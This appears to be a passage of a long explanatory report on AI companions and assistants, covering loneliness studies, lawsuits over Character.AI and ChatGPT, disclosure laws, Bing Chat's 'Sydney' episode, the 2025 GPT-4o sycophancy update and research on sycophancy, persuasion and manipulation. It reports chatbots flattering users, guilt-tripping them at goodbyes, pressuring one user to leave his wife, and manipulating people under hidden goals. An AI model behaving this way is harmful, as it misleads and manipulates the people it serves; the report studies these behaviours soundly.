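| What the researchers assigned at random | Text or voice, and type of conversation | Chatbot or word games | Nothing |
| Main result | Heavier use went with more loneliness and dependence, and less socialising | No significant overall effect on social health or relationships | Sustained use went with slightly lower well-being |

Fang and colleagues' result sounds more alarming than Guingrich and Graziano's, but it is weaker evidence about what chatbot use causes. Fang and colleagues randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants largely decided how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's trial had one, which makes it the best test of the three, but it covered only ten minutes a day for three weeks. People who seek out a companion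 and talk to it for hours may react differently.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to studying such people. Those who used Character.AI more intensively at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both associations were weak: a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and a one-standard-deviation decrease in that time was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations lower well-being. Multiplying them gives an indirect association of roughly 0.02, too small to notice in an individual.

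Zhang and colleagues interpret this as chatbots displacing human company. But they measured time with people only at the second survey, so it is equally possible that people who had lost touch with friends turned to Character.AI. Another problem is that 62.9 per cent of participants dropped out, though many did so because they had left the recruitment website. Those who completed the second survey had started with lower well-being and less intensive use than those who dropped out. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but adjustment cannot show what happened to the participants who left.

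Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Many people can evidently leave, though those who had used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later. Using it mainly for companionship did not predict continued use.

Researchers also disagree about what to call these relationships. De Freitas considers "attachment" the right word because users seek closeness to their companion, turn to it for comfort, are distressed at losing it and may gain confidence from it in the rest of their lives. He concedes that the evidence for the gain in confidence is the most tentative. A 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* doubts that either "attachment" or "addiction" is appropriate.

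The evidence of distress is fairly strong. After Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, users' posts became sadder and more often described the loss of the companion's whole personality. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet. But people also grieve for relationships that were good for them, and the longer studies have not shown that companions generally distress users in ordinary use or cause them to lose human company.

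### The cases against Character.AI

Companion apps could seriously harm a few vulnerable people even if their average effects are small. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Garcia alleged that he had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot and that the product's design had contributed to his death.

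In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. In such a ruling, the judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and the companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. The Florida case ended without a finding on whether the chatbot caused the death.

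Kentucky's attorney general sued the company the same month, alleging that it had endangered children and misled the public about the product's safety. The state is suing under consumer protection law, so a settlement with the families does not resolve its case.

### Disclosure laws and the limits of "I am an AI"

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it is human, and to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. When operators know that users are minors, they must remind these users at least every three hours to take a break and tell them that the chatbot is not a person. They must also take reasonable measures against certain sexual content for these users. People injured by a violation can sue.

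The European Union's AI Act has imposed a similar duty of disclosure since 2 August 2026, except where it is obvious that the system is an AI. The Act's ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

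De Freitas and colleagues suggest that manipulative farewells fit this ban. Such farewells may impair a decision, but a delay of a minute or so hardly counts as significant harm. A regulator would presumably have to show how they affect someone who encounters them every night, which the experiments did not test.

Mindless anthropomorphism probably limits how well disclosure can protect users from manipulation. Every participant who chatted with Jessie knew it was an AI, but 43 per cent of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply answered politely. One told Jessie to "take care of yourself too".

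California's three-hour reminders also come too late to address this problem, since the apps in the audit resisted a goodbye after only four exchanges. Break reminders might still help a teenager who has lost track of time, but none of the trials described here tested them. A reminder could even prompt a user to say goodbye, only for the app to try to talk them out of leaving.

The evidence for a neutral farewell is stronger. In the experiment, people who received one left after an average of 16 seconds, and Flourish's replies show that a working product can use one. A rule against guilt, threats and withheld information in reply to a goodbye would be fairly easy to check, since an auditor could repeat the procedure De Freitas and colleagues used. Such a rule would not address everything that keeps people in a conversation before they decide to leave.

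Age limits could protect children from the whole product if they work. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Luka added age checks to Replika after the Italian order, including a 24-hour wait for anyone who failed. By April 2025, the Garante had found that users could get round the wait by opening a private browser window and entering a different email address. Someone who had registered with a false date of birth could also later change it to show that they were a child and keep their access.

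For adults, De Freitas recommends keeping the features that comfort people, such as constant availability, and removing simulated distress and abrupt changes of personality. Avoiding abrupt changes may conflict with other safety measures, because suddenly removing harmful content can also change a companion people are attached to. Zhang and colleagues go further and suggest designing companions to join in conversations and activities with the user's family and friends. That would directly address the loss of human company, but it is still only a proposal, and a company that earns more when people talk to its chatbot has little reason to try it.

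## Bing Chat in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2025

General assistants can also draw users into emotional exchanges, even though companies sell them as tools for finding information or getting work done. In February 2023 Microsoft gave testers access to Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for about two hours on 14 February, and the newspaper published the transcript two days later.

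Roose asked Bing Chat about its operating rules and encouraged it to describe its darkest wishes. It wrote about hacking computers and spreading misinformation, then called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and said it loved him. When Roose changed the subject, it returned to the subject of love. It told him he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife to be with it.

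Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the questions. On 17 February the company limited each conversation to five exchanges and each user to 50 exchanges a day, but it began relaxing the limits within days. A cap makes sense if long conversations cause the problem, but it would do little about a system that pressures people early on, as some companion apps do.

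Whether this was manipulation depends partly on whether manipulation requires intent. Sydney's replies appealed to Roose's emotions and gave him no good reason to leave his wife, so they fit the usual description. But Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately bypassing a person's ability to reason, and there is no evidence that anyone at Microsoft wanted this or that the model had a plan. They also distinguish the harm in the process, which disrespects a person's judgement even if the attempt fails, from any harmful outcome. Sydney's replies are a plausible case of process harm. Roose reported being unsettled and sleeping badly, but no lasting harm.

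The Bing Chat episode weakly supports the taxonomy's account of how manipulation arises, because nothing suggests that training rewarded declarations of love. GPT-4o is a better test, since OpenAI traced its behaviour to the reward signals.

### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

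OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company trains such updates. It takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, scoring the model's replies with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals determine what the model learns.

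The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new signal can weaken the existing ones without changing them, because it reduces their share of the total. In an invented example, the old signals give an honest reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the ratings signal gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If ratings make up a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, by 0.57 to 0.45. If they make up half, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.45.

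Ratings were probably only one cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. Memory lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, which presumably gives it more of a user's opinions to agree with. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

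The update then passed OpenAI's tests:

- **Offline evaluations.** These run the model on fixed sets of prompts. The results generally looked good, but none of the sets used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy.
- **A/B tests.** A small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it. The measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly checked whether training had raised the number it was meant to raise.
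- **Safety evaluations.** The tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.
- **Hands-on testing.** Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off". They had not flagged sycophancy explicitly, and some were more worried about its tone and style.

When the testers' impressions conflicted with the favourable numbers, OpenAI went with the numbers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this the biggest mistake. Only the testers noticed the problem during the process, but a feeling that something is "slightly off" is hard to use as a reason to stop a product that users like.

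OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates. These are sensible changes to how it checks models, but none commits it to stop training on users' ratings. Training may therefore still push models towards flattery, which OpenAI would have to detect with the new tests.

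The GPT-4o case partly matches the taxonomy's 2021 warning about agents optimised for the same metrics as recommender systems. In both, a company optimises a measure of what users like and assumes that this is good for them. But a thumbs-up records approval rather than time spent, and the problems OpenAI described were bad advice and validation rather than excessive use. The bargaining models of Lewis and colleagues are a closer precedent.

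Users may also fail to recognize the harm at the time. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. Anthropic found that some conversations had undermined users' ability to make decisions, and that users had initially rated such conversations positively.

### What flattery does to users

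Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether a sycophantic adviser changes how people see their own conflicts. In two of their three experiments, American participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the forum's members. In the other, participants talked to GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their past.

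| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" label varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The percentages compare people who got the sycophantic adviser with those who got the critical one. In the live chat, the two groups differed by about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right and half a point for making amends. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those with the critical adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those with the sycophantic one.

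People also trusted the flattering adviser more. In the experiment that varied tone and in the live chat, they rated its competence 6 to 8 per cent higher and its integrity 6 to 9 per cent higher, and were 13 per cent more willing to use it again. Across all three experiments, they rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent better. OpenAI's explanation requires this pattern, since training on such ratings would reward the adviser that made people less willing to apologise. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers only to people's stated willingness to use the adviser again, which is much weaker than emotional dependence.

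A machine-like tone did not reduce the effect on people's judgements. Neither did telling them that the reply came from an AI, although they trusted it less than a reply they thought a person had written. An "I am an AI" notice therefore seems unlikely to protect users from flattery.

The effect sizes are harder to interpret because the experiments had no neutral adviser. For the live chat, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers considered neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live chat, so some participants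 may have been right not to apologise.

The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025 to find out how common sycophancy is. On general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's actions 39 per cent of the time, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models therefore endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as humans did on these questions, a larger difference than the "49% more often" stated in the abstract. The comparison counts only replies that clearly took a side, which for the typical model were 885 of 3,027.

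On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average. The rates ranged from 18 per cent for Gemini to 79 per cent for Qwen, according to The Decoder. In this test the models could answer only guilty or not guilty, so random answers would have sided with the writer 50 per cent of the time. The test needs a matching set of posts whose writers were judged innocent to distinguish flattery from poor judgement. A third set described potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of these on average, again counting only replies that took a side.

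The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their developers have since released several newer generations, so the 2025 scores are not a ranking of today's assistants. Withdrawing the April update could not have ended the problem, because the GPT-4o in these tests dated from November 2024, months before the update, and like the other ten models it endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

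Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require audits of this kind before release. Such audits would address the gap in OpenAI's testing, although an audit that counts only explicit approval would miss a model that helps with a bad plan without comment.

### What makes a model persuasive

Sycophancy mostly confirms what people already think, whereas persuasion moves them towards a different view. Persuasion can be legitimate, and Akbulut and colleagues call it rational when it offers facts and reasons that a person can examine. They count misrepresenting information to avoid that examination as manipulation.

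*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; also in *Science*) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after. Conversation moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a persuasive message did. In a follow-up with GPT-4o a month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

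Giving models information about the user to personalise their arguments, such as the user's initial opinion, age or party, added only 0.43 percentage points of persuasion on average and never more than one point. Among eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be persuasive. Some psychological techniques, including appeals to the user's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the researchers didn't assign the number of claims at random, so the claims themselves may not explain all of this.

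Accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when instructed to supply information and 78 per cent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. False claims do not seem to be why the models persuade people, though, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

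This makes it hard to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A long list of facts looks like an appeal to reason, but few people can check 22 claims during a chat, and six or seven of them would be wrong. These results suggest that an agent can be more effective by overwhelming a stranger with information than by exploiting what it knows about a user, which is the risk described in the taxonomy.

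Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Weidinger was a senior author. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Some participants read one-sided information cards. Others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one condition the researchers also told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another they told it not to deceive people or invent information.

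In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies used a manipulative technique when it was instructed to, and 8.8 per cent did when it was given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards, but the two versions did not differ significantly. In the other subjects, the version instructed to manipulate was more effective on some measures. It strengthened more people's existing views on investments and got more people to switch supplements. Overall, the model was most effective on investments and least effective on health.

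Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and guilt similarly did little to keep people talking to an AI companion. Disparaging other groups and making people doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Still, counting manipulative phrases would be a poor way to predict a model's influence. It would at least reveal attempts at manipulation, which Akbulut and colleagues consider harmful even when they fail.

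### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

Participants in these experiments faced little risk, whereas the lawsuits against OpenAI concern deaths and severe mental illness. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the suit the first of its kind against OpenAI. The Raines allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family. According to Carrier Management (2025), they also allege that OpenAI knew GPT-4o's memory, imitation of empathy and "sycophantic level of validation" would endanger vulnerable users without safeguards.

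These features are close to the ones the taxonomy warned about. But Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so OpenAI's admission about that update does not establish what happened to him. His family's case concerns the design of GPT-4o since its launch in May 2024.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Such advice is relevant, but it would not rule out that other replies in the same conversations made things worse.

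More suits followed, alleging several kinds of harm. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. If true, this would be a case of overreliance on advice, which need not involve flattery or attachment.

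The courts' rulings so far are procedural and do not decide whether ChatGPT caused a death. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 California cases, including the Raines', in one court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a separate federal suit can also continue. The suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, and alleges that ChatGPT had validated his belief that she was spying on him.
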